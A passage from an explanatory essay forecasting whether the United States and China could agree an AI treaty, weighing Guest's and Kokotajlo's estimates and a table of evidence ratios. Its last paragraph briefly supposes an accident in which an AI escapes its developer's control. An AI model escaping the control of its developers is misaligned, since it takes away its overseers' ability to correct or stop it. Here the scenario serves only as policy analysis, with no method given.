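The same meetings included talks on containing the growth of nuclear weapons, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Progress in those talks would be useful evidence about whether an AI treaty is feasible, because it would show that these two leaders can agree on limits.

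### Forecasts and what should change them

Oliver Guest, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, made an unusually explicit forecast in 2023. He considered an agreement between the United States and China to regulate large training runs. He assumed that policymakers and the public in both countries had become so worried about extreme risks that drastic measures were possible, and that advocates were pushing hard for an agreement. He then estimated:

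- a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would settle on what they wanted
- a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow

Multiplying these gives 42%, which he rounded to 40%. He expected such talks to succeed eventually unless a catastrophe came first. He estimated that signing would take about four years from the surge in concern, with a 90% chance of it taking between two and eight. To get this estimate, he averaged the times for five groups of past agreements, such as bilateral nuclear arms control (3.4 years), then allowed for the urgency leaders would feel.

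The 40% chance of a treaty assumes that the surge in concern has already happened. If the chance of such a surge is 25%, the overall chance of a treaty falls to 10%. Guest says a highly motivated country could address disputes like the one Friedman describes by offering the other country concessions on unrelated issues.

Kokotajlo's team gives a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Guest's 40% would imply the same range if the chance of the surge were between about 12% and 50%. The forecasts concern different agreements, and both are guesses by people who would like to see such an agreement, but they don't obviously conflict.

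Timing makes the lower end of Kokotajlo's range seem more plausible. His median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Even if the surge in concern had come at the end of 2026, Guest's estimate would put the signing at the end of 2030. A treaty would be signed in time only if negotiators moved about twice as fast as Guest expects, or if AI progressed more slowly than Kokotajlo expects.

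The general decline in treaty-making should change these forecasts very little. We can estimate the change by writing the chance of a treaty as odds (10% is 1 to 9) and multiplying them by a ratio, which is how likely the evidence would be if a treaty were coming divided by how likely it would be if one were not. The ratios in the table are rough judgments, and each row starts again from 10%.

| Evidence | Ratio | 10% becomes |
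|---|---|---|
| Fewer new treaties worldwide since 2000 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Both governments publish the same rules for reporting AI incidents | 2 | 18% |
| Each lets the other inspect a data centre, even as a trial | 5 | 36% |
| One of them abandons the AI dialogue | 0.3 | 3% |
| A developer trains a frontier model on a few hundred chips | 0.3 | 3% |

The decline in new treaties is mostly in bilateral agreements on subjects such as loans, so we would expect nearly the same decline whether or not two rivals were about to limit AI. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. Forecasters who know about the decline have already allowed for it, so lowering their estimates because of it would count it twice.

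Inspections deserve a much higher likelihood ratio because a government that doesn't intend to accept limits has little reason to let a rival into its data centres. Cheap training would make a treaty much less feasible because inspectors could no longer rely on finding large facilities.

It is harder to tell whether a serious accident would make a treaty more likely. If both governments concluded that an AI had escaped its developer's control, the accident could lead to international agreements, as Chernobyl did for nuclear safety. If one government blamed the other, the accident might end the talks. Bessent has already said that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead.
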